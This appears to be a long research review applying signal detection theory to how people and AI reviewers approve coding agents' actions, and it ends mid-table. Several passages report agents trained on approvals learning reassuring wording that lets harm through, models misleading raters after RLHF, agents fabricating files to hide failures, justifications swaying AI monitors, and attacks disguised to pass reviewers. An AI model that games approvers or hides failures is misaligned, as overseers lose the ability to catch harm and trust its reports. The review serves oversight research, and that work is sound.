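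Statements of confidence strongly affected people's confidence in the expected direction, with "I am not sure" lowering it the most. Whether this helps depends on when the model uses each phrase. The models' internal probabilities separated right from wrong answers much better than people did when reading the models' ordinary explanations, with areas under the ROC curve of about 0.75 to 0.78 compared with 0.59 to 0.60. When Steyvers and colleagues selected the responses in which the stated confidence matched the model's internal confidence, people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

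Stated uncertainty can therefore add true information if it varies with the actual risk. An agent that wrote "I am not sure this is safe" above only its riskier commands could raise an approver's d′, whereas the same sentence above every command could only shift the criterion, and habituation would probably weaken even that effect. The models in this study (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o) are old, and current ones may be better or worse at stating their confidence. When the wording matched the model's confidence, people became better at recognising doubtful answers but did not choose better answers themselves, presumably because they didn't know a better one. An approver can use a warning more easily, since denying a doubtful command doesn't require knowing the right one.

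People also feel sure of wrong judgements that an explanation led them to make. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), people checked factual claims using a model's explanations, retrieved passages or both. On a scale from 0 to 1, their confidence averaged above 0.6 even when they were wrong. An approver's feeling that they understand the agent's description is therefore a poor guide to when the command needs a closer look.

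### Can people tell good advice from bad?

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) combined ten datasets in which people made decisions with and without AI advice. The tasks included diagnosing skin cancer, spotting deepfake videos and predicting whether offenders would be rearrested. The data contained more than 41,000 judgements by 1,229 people.

When the AI's advice contradicted their own judgement, people adopted it in 34% of the cases where it was correct. They kept their own answer in 80% of the cases where the advice was wrong. Berger and colleagues count following correct advice as a hit and following wrong advice as a false alarm. For an approver, wrong advice is the signal and rejecting it is the "yes" response, so the rates need converting:

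| | Rate | Approver's term |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected wrong advice | 80% | Hit rate |
| Rejected correct advice | 66% | False-alarm rate |

This gives d′ = 0.84 − 0.41 = 0.43 and c = −½(0.84 + 0.41) = −0.63. People could barely distinguish good advice from bad, and they leaned towards rejecting both. The calculation pools ten quite different datasets, and Berger and colleagues found that d′ and c both varied widely between them.

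These figures cover only the cases in which people disagreed with the AI, about a third of the total, so the lean towards rejection does not necessarily contradict the studies in which approvers lean towards approval. An approver seldom has a different command in mind when the agent proposes one, so there is no earlier answer to hold on to. The low d′ is more likely to carry over to approvers than the direction of the bias, because it reflects how little people can infer about advice from the advice itself.

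Four of the datasets included 16 conditions in which the AI explained its advice, adding 50,390 decisions by 1,423 people. Berger and colleagues found that explanations made no clear overall difference to people's ability to discriminate or to their bias. The explanations included highlighted words, heat maps and similar past examples, so a language model's fluent justification could have a different effect. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a prompt becomes safer when the agent explains itself.

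Advice can also change people's standards without changing how well they perform. Benk and Miller tested this in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* by giving 290 people word puzzles. In each puzzle, participants judged whether a given theme was present among 16 words. Some worked alone. Others received a recommendation from an AI that was right 70% of the time, with or without an explanation or tools for exploring alternatives. Another group could explore the evidence with the AI's help but received no recommendation.

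| Assistance | Change in criterion compared with working alone |
|---|---|
| Recommendation | −0.19 |
| Recommendation with explanation | −0.34 |
| Recommendation with tools for exploring alternatives | −0.21 |
| Exploration without a recommendation | −0.09 (not significant) |

People who received recommendations required less evidence before deciding that a theme was present. Neither overall accuracy nor d′ differed significantly between the groups. The shifts were modest, but if an approver's criterion moved 0.34 towards approving, a hit rate of 60% would fall to about 47%.

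However, the experiment does not show that recommendations make people approve more. A "hit" in the puzzle was finding a theme that was really there, so a lower criterion meant that people were more ready to answer "yes, there is a theme". It did not mean that they were more ready to agree with the AI, which could also recommend answering "no". The criterion values therefore do not measure readiness to approve, even with the sign reversed. For approvers, the experiment supports only the general point that advice can change how much evidence people require while their accuracy stays about the same.

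People who knew more about the task had higher d′ but did not differ in criterion, and Benk and Miller conclude that expertise gives no protection against the bias. The participants were all lay people, so expertise here means skill at word puzzles. More knowledgeable people could also have the same average criterion as others even if recommendations shifted it by a different amount. A professional who reads shell commands every day might rely less on an agent's account, or might trust it more after seeing it be right many times.

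### When another model reads the account

Researchers can show an AI reviewer the same request with different descriptions of the action, which is hard to do with a person who remembers the first one. Chen and colleagues did this to study how the reviewer is affected when the agent says it checked carefully.

Five language models reviewed an assistant's recommendations in 19 tasks, such as choosing a restaurant that was affordable and had good food and service. Each recommendation either met all the requirements or broke exactly one. The reviewing models also saw customer reviews, which always included one that revealed the broken requirement. Chen and colleagues then changed only the assistant's account of how it had reached its recommendation. Their hit and false-alarm rates mean the same as an approver's. When the reviews did not identify which restaurant they described, the averages were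 as follows:

| Assistant's account | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 39% | 2.42 | −0.94 |
| Four-step summary | 99% | 50% | 2.25 | −1.12 |
| Detailed walk-through of each requirement | 100% | 60% | 2.66 | −1.59 |
| Walk-through with an extra claim of verification | 100% | 60% | 2.68 | −1.58 |

Longer accounts made the models reject more good recommendations and did not persuade them to accept flawed ones. In the most affected model, Alibaba's Qwen3-Next-80B, the false alarm rate rose from 58% without an account to 96% with the most elaborate one. The rates for the two Anthropic models rose much less, from 22% to 30% and from 26% to 37%.

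Missing labels caused some of the false alarms. In about 60% of them, the models' stated reason was that it was unclear which restaurant a review described. This reason disappeared when Chen and colleagues labelled the reviews, and Qwen's false-alarm rate with the most detailed account fell from 96% to 65%. Even with labels, Qwen's rate rose from 25% to 65% as the accounts became more detailed. Some models seemed to require a review to confirm each claim in the account, and rejected the recommendation otherwise.

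Chen and colleagues interpret the change as a shift in the criterion, with sensitivity unchanged. The averages support this, but the case is weaker for Qwen. Its reported criterion fell from −1.29 to −2.05. Combined with its false-alarm rates, this implies that measured d′ fell from about 2.2 to 0.7. The hit rate was already as high as the test could measure, so a rise in false alarms had to lower measured d′. For true d′ to have stayed at 2.2, the hit rate would have had to rise above 99.99%. Each model judged only 57 flawed recommendations per condition (19 tasks, three times each), far too few to tell whether the hit rate rose that high.

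The near-perfect hit rate also depends on the evidence on display. The review that contradicted the assistant was always a few lines away, however thorough the assistant claimed to have been. The experiment therefore shows that the assistant's account did not make these models ignore contrary evidence in front of them. As Chen and colleagues say, it can't show what happens when that evidence is missing or hard to recognise. Visible evidence is not always enough for people either. Players of Wauters's game approved a harmful script whose contents were on the screen.

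Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, tested what happens when the contrary evidence is missing. They asked 15 current language models from nine vendors to approve or refuse an agent's actions. The models saw only the agent's own description in one condition and, in the other, a card that separate software generated from the action itself. Each model judged 23 harmful and 11 harmless requests, four times each per condition.

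| | Agent's description | System-generated card |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 30% | 98% |
| Harmless requests refused | 0% | 16% |

All 15 models caught more harmful requests with the card. Individual catch rates ranged from 13% to 52% with the agent's description and from 90% to 100% with the card.

Most of the false alarms came from a flaw in the test materials. To avoid using real content, Kodathala and colleagues filled messages and files with placeholder text, which was visible on the card but not in the agent's description. Of the models' 103 refusals of harmless requests, 88 mentioned the placeholder. Without those refusals, the false-alarm rate would have been about 2%. The placeholder can't explain the higher catch rate, which would have been 92% even if every refusal that mentioned it had counted as a miss.

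With only the agent's description, the overall rates give a d′ of about 2.6 after a correction for the zero false alarms, but they combine harmful requests that the models could recognise with others that they couldn't. The models caught 96% of harmful requests when the description happened to repeat the suspicious detail. They caught none of three other kinds, whose descriptions contained nothing suspicious. One harmful and one harmless request even had identical descriptions, so no approver, human or machine, could have told them apart without more information.

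The two experiments are therefore consistent, because Chen's reviewers had contrary evidence and caught nearly every error, while Kodathala's had to rely on the agent's description and missed most of the harm. With the card in view, removing the agent's description changed at most two of any model's 34 decisions.

People might not ignore the description so easily. Kodathala and colleagues also simulated an approver who believes the agent's words whenever they are shown. This approver allowed 54% of harmful actions when it saw the agent's words, with or without the card, but only 5% when it saw the card without them. The simulation's rules guarantee a result of this kind, so it is not evidence about people. However, the participant who trusted a log over the browser did behave like this simulated approver.

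It is unclear whether people would become more suspicious of long accounts, as Chen's models did, because Steyvers's participants became more confident. Chen and colleagues told their models that they were independent reviewers, that the assistant was sometimes wrong and that they should verify its claims. These instructions could encourage a model to doubt every extra claim. Models don't always become more suspicious either. Kodathala and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Za and colleagues in which agents' justifications made AI monitors more likely to approve actions that broke the rules.

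### When approval becomes a reward

Training can change how an agent describes its actions. Many language models learn partly from people's ratings. Developers could use approvals and denials in the same way, rewarding an agent when a person approves its request.

If the agent earns one point for each approval and nothing for a denial, a harmless request earns 1 − F on average and a harmful one earns 1 − H. The agent gains H − F by proposing something harmless instead. This incentive is 0.60 with the balanced approver, but only about 0.11 with a hit rate of 13.6%, as in Anthropic's coding study, and an assumed false-alarm rate of 3%. Approvers who miss most harmful requests therefore also give the agent little incentive to avoid them.

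The same reward also affects how the agent describes its actions. Suppose 1% of requests are harmful, and the agent can learn to write more informatively or more reassuringly for the balanced approver:

| Wording | H | F | Average reward | Incentive to avoid harm (H − F) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 80% | 20% | 0.79 | 0.60 |
| More informative | 90% | 10% | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| More reassuring | 50% | 4.6% | 0.95 | 0.45 |

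Both changes earn more reward than plain wording. Reassurance earns the most, although it lets through five times as much harm as the informative wording. The reward counts every denial as a failure, including those that prevent harm. Training makes whichever wording gets more approvals more common, even if the agent has no intention to mislead.

Training could also favour actions whose harm is hard to recognise. Players of Wauters's game approved the harmful script `npm run analyze` more often than the harmless deletion of build output, so an agent rewarded for those approvals would learn to prefer the script.

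Wen and colleagues (2024) showed a similar effect in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model to produce responses that people rate highly. Participants had three to ten minutes to judge whether a model's answers were correct. After training, the models were better at convincing people but no better at the tasks. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by about 24 percentage points on questions about a text and 18 points on programming problems. In an approval system, these would be extra misses. The participants judged answers rather than actions. They also had little time, but many approvers spend only seconds on a prompt.

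In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi extend this concern to agents. They describe a possible feedback loop in which tired overseers approve quickly and accept any fluent reason. If developers treat those approvals as successes, training favours confident summaries and oversimplified plans that are easy to skim. These encourage people to check less, so the next round of approvals is less reliable. They also worry that an agent could learn which problems its overseer is unlikely to notice.

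Each step in the loop is plausible, and Wen's experiment supports the link between human ratings and misleading answers. But Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue for the loop without showing that any deployed agent has gone through all of it. The loop would weaken if developers didn't reward approvals directly, or if they penalised approved actions that later turned out to be harmful. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi accept that human preferences can have a place in training, provided developers check approvals against independent measures of how good the oversight was.

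### Seeing the agent's work independently

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue more broadly that keeping a human in the loop works only "if the human can independently see into the loop". Current agents mostly present their work through plans, reasoning and summaries that they write themselves, and these accounts can be wrong. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi cite research in which models' stated reasoning did not reflect what had driven their behaviour, and in which agents concealed a failure by fabricating files or substituting other sources. An approver who checks an action only by reading the agent's account will repeat any error in it.

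The comparison by Kodathala and colleagues supports this argument for AI approvers. The card helped because its contents came from the action and not from the agent. The best evidence so far for human approvers is less direct, and an independent view has its own drawbacks. Agents produce long records of plans, tool calls and intermediate results, often faster than anyone can read them. Participants in the first study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found such records wordy and repetitive, and they missed small but important errors despite having the records. A person with too much to read has good reason to go back to the agent's summary.

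Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi agree that better explanations and fuller logs are necessary but doubt that they are enough. People seldom study explanations in detail, and an explanation can be wrong or fix the agent's view in someone's mind before they have formed their own. Their doubt about explanations fits the ten-dataset advice study, in which explanations brought no consistent improvement. The study is weaker evidence about logs, because an approver can use them to check facts and not just to read the AI's reasons for its answer.

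Summaries from separate software could reduce the approver's reading, but the approver then has to trust that software. Hossain and colleagues warn that a confident but incorrect summary could cause the same overreliance that their design is meant to prevent. They address this by linking each statement in the summary to the recorded events behind it, so that the approver can check the statements that matter.

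Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi also suggest comparing agents' summaries with the raw logs afterward to find cases where they differ. A reviewer can do this without the time pressure of a live prompt. They also propose tracking whether an agent's writing becomes more confident or easier to skim as its user tires. This would be a warning that the agent was adapting to weak oversight, although a shorter summary could also be a sensible response to someone who has stopped reading long ones. Measuring how many harmful requests people catch with each style of writing would help distinguish these two explanations.

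## How well does the model fit, and how should its quantities be measured?

The basic signal detection model assumes that every request is either harmful or harmless, that the evidence for each kind follows a bell curve of the same width, and that the reviewer has only two possible answers. Approval prompts fit none of these assumptions exactly. Researchers can work around most of the mismatches, but if they ignore them, a change in reviewers' leniency can look like a change in their ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

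### Who decides what counts as harmful?

Harm comes in degrees, so the percentage of sessions counted as harmful depends on the cut-off. When Anthropic examined real Claude Code sessions that its safety systems had flagged, a model graded the harm in each from 0 to 10. A 0 was a reversible action such as overwriting a scratch file, a 7 was damage such as deleting rows from a live database, and a 10 was irreversible harm to a whole company. A second scale measured how explicitly the user had asked for the action, since deleting a database is fine if the user wants it gone. With a cut-off of 7, 6.3% of manually approved sessions contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of sessions in auto mode. Manually approved sessions had the higher percentage at every cut-off tested.

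Even if no fact settles which requests are harmful, an approver's hit rate can be measured against a chosen standard of harm. Langer and colleagues address the same problem when they apply signal detection theory to people who look for unfair AI decisions, because people disagree about what is fair. They argue that someone has to choose a standard of fairness first. Sensitivity and bias then describe how people perform against that standard, and a different standard can give different values.

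Yan distinguished two such standards, what the task needed and what the participant wanted. Approval of the seven overreach actions ranged from 21% for a public post about the user's travels to 88% for the call to the airport, so participants did not find them equally objectionable.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* shows how much the choice of reviewer can matter, though its three "reviewers" were a language model playing different roles. The pragmatic reviewer labelled 87 of 125 actions safe, and the cautious one only 45. If an approver denied exactly the 38 actions that the pragmatic reviewer did not label safe, and those were all among the cautious reviewer's 80, the approver's hit rate would be 100% by the pragmatic reviewer's labels but just under half by the cautious reviewer's. The labels also mix the question of whether an action should be denied with whether a person should check it.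 Many of the actions not labelled safe were ones that a person should check, and a person who checks an action may rightly approve it.

People can sometimes agree on which requests are more harmful without agreeing on which ones count as harmful. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), a study of when language models choose to act, gives each question an evidence score and plots the share of "yes" answers against it. The slope of the curve takes the place of d′, and the point where the curve crosses 50% takes the place of c. Researchers could plot the share of requests that approvers deny against graded harm in the same way. They would still need someone to grade the harm, but they would not need to choose a cutoff above which a request counts as harmful.

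### Do the two curves have the same width?

Harmful requests may vary more than harmless ones, since they range from wiping a disk to running a script with an innocent name. If so, the harmful curve is wider. Let its centre be μ and its standard deviation σ, and keep the harmless curve at 0 with a standard deviation of 1. The two rates then give

z(F) = −k

z(H) = (μ − k)/σ

The usual formula for d′ now depends on the cut-off k. With μ = 2 and σ = 1.5, for example:

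| Cut-off k | F | H | d′ from the usual formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.9% | 74.8% | 1.67 |
| 2 | 2.3% | 50.0% | 2.00 |
| 3 | 0.1% | 25.2% | 2.33 |

From the top of this table to the bottom, the approver only becomes more lenient, but d′ rises as if they had also become more perceptive. When people become more lenient, as they do when harmful items are rare, a constant d′ could therefore hide a real loss of sensitivity.

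Martin, Dubé and Coovert tested the equal-width assumption in 2018 with a simulated inbox that contained ordinary phishing emails and spear-phishing emails, which attackers tailor to their target. The equal-width model worked well enough that they saw no need for the more complicated one. More targeted attacks brought the two curves closer together without changing their widths. People's accuracy on the spear-phishing emails was only 40%. The study is good evidence that the equal-width model suits email, but commands could vary more than emails in how obvious their harm is.

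A single pair of hit and false-alarm rates can't reveal the width of the harmful curve. Graded answers can. Hakim et al. (2020) asked people to rate how suspicious emails were instead of calling each one phishing or genuine. Each step on such a scale acts as a separate cut-off, so the ratings give several points on the ROC curve. If the model is right, plotting z(H) against z(F) gives a straight line with a slope of 1/σ, or 0.67 in the example. A researcher can then calculate

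d_a = μ × √(2/(1 + σ²))

which is 1.57 at all three cut-offs in the table and equals d′ when the widths are the same.

### Can the cut-off move on its own?

The theory is most useful if sensitivity stays the same when bias changes. *Represented but misread* (2026) tested this with language models that judged whether a person or an AI had written a text. The researchers told the models that either 20% or 80% of the texts came from an AI. In the 14 comparisons where the models gave a usable mix of answers throughout, the criterion always shifted reliably, but d′ did so in only 3, with an average change in d′ of 0.10. The experiments on rare targets suggest much the same about people, whose criterion changed a great deal while their sensitivity barely changed.

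In another 24 of the 72 comparisons, the criterion didn't move because the model gave the same answer to nearly every text regardless of the stated share. Approvers who accept almost everything create the same problem, because they deny so few actions that a researcher can hardly tell whether a change to the prompt affected their judgement.

### Answers other than yes and no

Before approving or rejecting a request, approvers can ask the agent a question or change the request. In *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), participants judged whether their teammates were people or AI and could answer "Not sure". The researchers excluded those answers when calculating d′, which avoids forcing doubtful answers into either category but also removes the hardest cases.

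Take the balanced approver (80% hits, 20% false alarms), and suppose they ask a question whenever the evidence falls within half a standard deviation of the cut-off. They then ask about 28% of requests, and their scores depend on how a researcher counts the questions:

| Questions count as | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (left out) | 88% | 12% | 2.30 | 0 |
| Denials | 91% | 37% | 1.68 | −0.50 |
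| Approvals | 63% | 9% | 1.68 | 0.50 |

Leaving the questions out inflates d′ from 1.68 to 2.30. Counting them first as denials and then as approvals gives the correct d′ both times and two points on the ROC curve. The theory therefore still works with a third answer if that answer means "somewhere in between". An edit doesn't always mean that, because an approver may be sure that a command is dangerous and know how to fix it. The simplest way to score an edit is by whether the action that finally runs is harmful.

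"Always allow" is harder to fit into the model because one answer settles many later requests. In Yan's rule-setting group, 10 "allow" rules let 15 overreach actions run automatically, and 16 "never" rules blocked 31. An "always allow" rule should meet a stricter standard than a single approval, since a mistaken rule can do harm through every later command it lets through. A fair report would give both the hit rate at the prompt and the share of all harmful actions, prompted or not, that the person stopped.

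The choice of "always allow" also depends on how informative the prompts are. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and file systems and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, approval was automatic, and in 31, the prompt contained too little information. A prompt for `python3 setup.py`, for example, gives the user as little information as one for `npm test`. The paper concludes that too many uninformative prompts push users to allow everything. An approver with a low d′, who learns almost nothing from a prompt, also loses little protection by switching it off, so choosing "always allow" can be reasonable. One practitioner told Salerno and colleagues that there was no way to go through all the requests.

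### Requests built to look harmless

Unlike a radar echo, a harmful request may come from an attacker who has written it to look routine. The distance between the curves then depends on the attacker's skill as well as the approver's. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) similarly say in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that effective error detection depends on how detectable the errors are, how able the overseer is and how well the available interventions work.

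Suppose an approver has a d′ of 3 for plain attacks and 0.5 for disguised ones, with a cut-off 1.5 standard deviations above the centre of the harmless curve. The approver denies 93% of the plain attacks, 16% of the disguised ones and 7% of harmless requests. The overall d′ is 2.56 in a test where nine tenths of the attacks are plain, and 0.78 in one where nine tenths are disguised. The approver is the same in both tests, so d′ depends on the set of requests as well as on the approver.

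An automated reviewer's miss rate on test attacks may also differ from its miss rate on real traffic. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested Claude Code's classifier with synthetic attacks. The classifier missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Anthropic warns against treating 7% as the miss rate on real traffic, because Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses.

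Even though sets of requests differ, d′ can still compare two groups of approvers who judge the same set. The group with the higher d′ is better at judging those requests, though not necessarily others. Test results can also carry over to ordinary use. Phishing emails that had fooled more people in the field also fooled more people in Hakim et al.'s laboratory task. A careful tester would still report results for each kind of attack and add new kinds as attackers change their methods.

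The harmless requests matter just as much. If they are all as routine as listing the files in a folder, an approver can score well by denying anything unfamiliar. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* recommends including true but surprising statements alongside the errors, so that people can't score well just by being suspicious. The equivalent for approvers is an alarming command that has a good reason, such as deleting build output.

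### Perfect scores

Approvers often see so few harmful requests in a test that they catch all or none of them. The usual correction, which adds ½ to each count and 1 to each total, keeps d′ finite, but the value it gives a perfect approver depends on the length of the test:

| Requests of each kind | Corrected H | Corrected F | d′ after a perfect score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 87.5% | 12.5% | 2.30 |
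| 10 | 95.5% | 4.5% | 3.38 |
| 100 | 99.5% | 0.5% | 5.16 |

Comparing someone who took the short test with someone who took the long one would therefore be misleading. It is also better to correct every approver's rates than only the perfect ones, so that the same calculation applies to everyone.

### What pooling hides

Researchers often avoid small counts by adding everyone's answers together. This creates a different error when people have different cut-offs. Take two approvers who both have a d′ of 2, one suspicious and one lenient:

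| | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious approver | 97.7% | 50.0% | 2.00 | −1 |
| Lenient approver | 50.0% | 2.3% | 2.00 | 1 |
| Both pooled | 73.9% | 26.1% | 1.28 | 0 |

The pooled figures match those of an unbiased person with much less sensitivity than either approver. More generally, if everyone has the same d′ and their criteria follow a bell curve with standard deviation s, pooling divides d′ by √(1 + s²). So the d′ of 1.81 calculated from the totals for Yan's first group is probably a little low. If s were 0.5, the typical participant's d′ would be about 2.02.

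Zloteanu and Vuorre (2024), in *A Tutorial for Deception Detection Analysis*, argue that averaging people's judgements of truths and lies into a percentage correct overlooks important variation and can confuse bias with the ability to detect lies (sensitivity). Even so, percentage correct and sensitivity were almost perfectly correlated in *How Analytic Approaches Shape Deception Detection Results*, a reanalysis of 32,776 judgements from 14 experiments. The two measures would diverge for approvers when harmful requests are rare, because someone who approved everything would be correct almost every time while showing no sensitivity.

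Zloteanu and Vuorre recommend a hierarchical model, also called a mixed model, which estimates individual differences and group averages together. For approver i and request j, a simple version is

Pr(deny) = Φ(d′ᵢ × x − cᵢ + uⱼ)

Here x is ½ for a harmful request and −½ for a harmless one, and uⱼ is how alarming request j looks compared with others of its kind. Without uⱼ, the formula gives the usual H and F for each person. The model assumes that d′, c and u each follow a bell curve and estimates the width of each curve.

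When someone has judged only a few requests, the model keeps their estimate close to the group average, and the estimate can move further away as they answer more. Someone who catches three attacks out of three therefore gets a slightly above-average d′ instead of an infinite one. The model also has a term for individual requests, so it doesn't count a hundred people's answers to one script as a hundred independent observations of harmful requests in general. Hossain and colleagues allowed for variation between people and between scenarios, because each person made 12 decisions and the scenarios recurred. Vuorre and Zloteanu (2023) provide a companion notebook with code for fitting signal detection models of this kind.

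Even a hierarchical model can't separate individual differences from chance when each person sees only one harmful request, as in Anthropic's study.

### How many harmful requests does a test need?

To estimate a hit rate to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence, the number of harmful requests needed is about

n = 1.96² × H(1 − H)/0.05²

The required sample is largest when H is 50%, at 384 harmful requests. If H is 13.6%, as in Anthropic's study, 181 are enough, but researchers seldom know H beforehand. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, an approver would have to read about 384,000 prompts to see 384 harmful requests. At eight seconds each, that would take more than 850 hours.

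When several people share the judging, the test becomes less precise because each person's answers tend to resemble each other. If 38 people each judged about ten harmful requests, and answers from the same person had a correlation of 0.2, the test would need roughly 1,075 harmful requests to be as precise as one with about 380 independent answers.

A small test can be misleading. An approver who denies five harmful requests out of five could still have a true miss rate of up to 45%, at 95% confidence. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* reaches the same bound when it screens test questions with five runs of an AI model. To rule out a miss rate above 5% at the same confidence, the approver would have to deny 59 harmful requests out of 59.

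An estimate of d′ also needs plenty of harmless requests, because z changes quickly when the false-alarm rate is near zero. With a hit rate of 50%, a false-alarm rate of 3%, and 384 requests each of the harmful and harmless kinds, d′ has a margin of error of about 0.28. Increasing only the harmless requests to 3,840 reduces the margin to about 0.15. Harmless requests are common, so collecting more of them is usually easy.

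Harmful requests are not, so a tester has to plant them. But planting changes the base rate, and approvers may notice. Consider an approver with a d′ of 2, when 1 request in 1,000 is harmful and a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm. If the approver learns the new base rate and adjusts perfectly, planting has these effects:

| Harmful requests added per 1,000 prompts | Best criterion | Hit rate |
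|---|---|---|
| None | 1.15 | 44% |
| 1 | 0.80 | 58% |
| 10 | −0.05 | 85% |

A test with ten planted requests could therefore produce a hit rate nearly twice that in ordinary use. People usually adjust less than this, but knowing that a test is under way could make them more suspicious. Anthropic's blind study, with one planted command per session, limited the problem, but a test like that needs hundreds of people.

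Planted requests can also be easy to spot. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* reports that a model told to state a falsehood refused and sometimes explained why, which revealed the trap. The test now uses code to insert errors after the model has replied. A planted command unrelated to the approver's project could be just as conspicuous.

The European Union's AI Act requires effective human oversight of high-risk AI systems. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, contrast checklists with experiments on whether overseers detect and correct bad outputs. A checklist can cheaply confirm that an overseer has received training and has a stop button, but it may not show whether they would press it. Experiments provide that evidence, but they are expensive and their results may not carry over to another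 setting. A checklist could at least require companies to report both a hit rate and a false-alarm rate, and to describe the requests on which they were measured.

### An experiment on base rate, deadlines and wording

No study of approval prompts has varied the base rate, the deadline and the agent's wording together. An experiment could do this with 768 people who use coding agents, each answering 200 prompts about a realistic project. At eight seconds a prompt, a session would take about 27 minutes.

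Half of the participants would see harmful requests on 20% of prompts and the other half on 2%. Half of each group would have five seconds per prompt and the rest as long as they liked, which makes four groups of 192 participants. Each participant's conditions should stay the same throughout a session, because people carry expectations and a hurried way of working from one block to the next.

The wording can vary from prompt to prompt. Some people would see a given command with a plain description, and others would see it with a reassuring one, such as "Routine cleanup, safe to run". Harmful and harmless commands would get reassuring descriptions equally often, so the reassurance would not help people tell them apart.

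Every participant would see four scored harmful requests, drawn in rotation from a large bank and placed at the same points in the session. Otherwise, a difference between the base rates could come from different commands or from tiredness. The groups with a 20% base rate would see 36 more harmful requests, which would not count towards the main comparison. The four scored requests would give 384 answers for each of the eight combinations of base rate, deadline and wording. Some of them should be blatantly destructive commands, because people who approve those have probably not read them.

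Participants would answer on a four-step scale from "certainly approve" to "certainly deny", which allows the researcher to check the widths of the curves. The experiment would record unanswered prompts separately. A miss would cost ten times as much of the participant's bonus as a false alarm. As in ordinary use, a denial would delay the work, while an approved harmful command would appear to run normally. A hierarchical model would then estimate d′ and c for each condition:

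| Change | Result | What it would show |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests become rarer | c rises, d′ stays the same | People need more evidence before denying, as in the low-prevalence effect |
| | c falls, d′ stays the same | People widen their idea of harm, as in the experiments with coloured dots |
| | d′ falls, and people approve even blatant commands | People have stopped reading some of the prompts |
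| A deadline is added | d′ falls, c stays the same | People judge on less evidence but do not lean further towards approval |
| | c rises, d′ stays the same | People become more willing to approve but judge as well as before |
| The account becomes reassuring | c rises, d′ stays the same | People still weigh the command but need more evidence to deny it |
| | d′ falls | The account has partly replaced inspection of the command |

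The size of the shift would also be informative. For an approver with a d′ of 2, the best criterion is 1.25 higher when 2% of requests are harmful than when 20% are. A smaller rise would mean that people adjusted too little to the base rate, and a larger one would mean that they became more lenient than the lower base rate justified.

Crossing the three factors would also show whether they worsen each other's effects. In the drift-diffusion model, haste magnifies any bias people already have. A deadline should therefore raise c more in the 2% groups, where people have more reason to expect a harmless request. If reassuring wording lowered d′ only under the deadline, people would probably be relying on the agent's account when they had no time to read the command. If it lowered d′ just as much without a deadline, giving people more time would not solve the problem.

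With these numbers, the experiment could estimate each factor's average effect on the hit rate to within about 4 percentage points, and how much one factor changes another's effect to within about 7. It would miss smaller interactions. A base rate of 2% is still 20 times as high as 1 in 1,000. Adding a group at 0.5%, with one harmful request per session, would help show whether the effect of rarity keeps growing, but it would need 768 more people to match the number of scored answers in one of the original groups.

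## Which changes make approval catch more harm?

An approver can catch more harm by telling harmful requests from harmless ones more accurately, or just by being more suspicious. By the rough estimate given earlier, Anthropic's testers had a d′ of 0.78. An approver with that d′ could catch half of the harmful requests by lowering the cut-off, but would then deny 22% of harmless ones. To catch half while denying only 3% of harmless requests, the approver would need a d′ of 1.88. Rewards, feedback and warnings are mostly meant to shift the cut-off, while better evidence raises d′. A filter in front of the approver changes the mix of requests they see.

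### Rewards, feedback and warnings

People should deny actions more readily when they earn more for catching a harmful one. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* tested whether rewards can offset rarity in a search for three targets, where the most common target appeared seven times as often as the rarest. In one experiment, 36 people earned seven points for finding the rarest target and one for the most common. In another, 36 different people earned two points for any target. The unequal points exactly offset the difference in frequency, so people maximising their expected points would have had no reason to favour either target. They still missed the rarest target more often, but the gap was smaller than with equal points. That comparison was exploratory and between different groups, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

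This fits Zheng and colleagues' dot experiment, in which payoffs moved people's criterion less than base rates did. A company that paid approvers for catching harmful requests might have to pay more than the formula gives. It would also have to charge them for false alarms, or they could earn the full bonus by denying everything.

Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, tested feedback instead. People with no medical training looked for cancer in mammograms, 4% of which showed it. After each block of images, one group read that they were missing about 40% of cancers and that most people miss 20%, whatever their real score. This group missed fewer cancers than people who got no feedback, but raised more false alarms. Their criterion was lower and their d′ was about the same.

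In a second experiment, the false message criticised people for both misses and false alarms. False alarms still rose, and misses did not reliably fall. Reducing both kinds of error requires more sensitivity, and the message gave people no way to improve theirs.

Appeals to conscience had mixed results. Signing a pledge to search carefully reduced misses and raised d′ when people looked for a letter T among Ls, but made no difference when they looked for cancer in mammograms. Reading a passage about the dangers of misdiagnosis reduced missed cancers, with no detectable rise in false alarms. Each group in these experiments had only 20 people, so the difference between the pledge and the passage may not be reliable.

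Telling people to be sceptical of the machine is easy, and many chatbots already display such a warning. *Interacting with fallible AI* (Peters and Scharlau, 2025) tested an instruction of this kind on 131 participants at Paderborn University and online. They classified images, first alone and then with advice from a pretend AI. The accuracy of the advice started at about 90%, fell in steps to 45%, and then recovered. Everyone was told that the AI was good at the task but made some errors. One group also read that the errors could be obvious to humans, that intuition was a useful guide when they weren't, and that participants should stay cautious and decide for themselves when to use the advice.

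| Change in d′ from working alone to having advice | Neutral instruction | Sceptical instruction |
|---|---|---|
| All advice | +0.89 | +0.85 |
| Correct advice | +1.5 | +1.4 |
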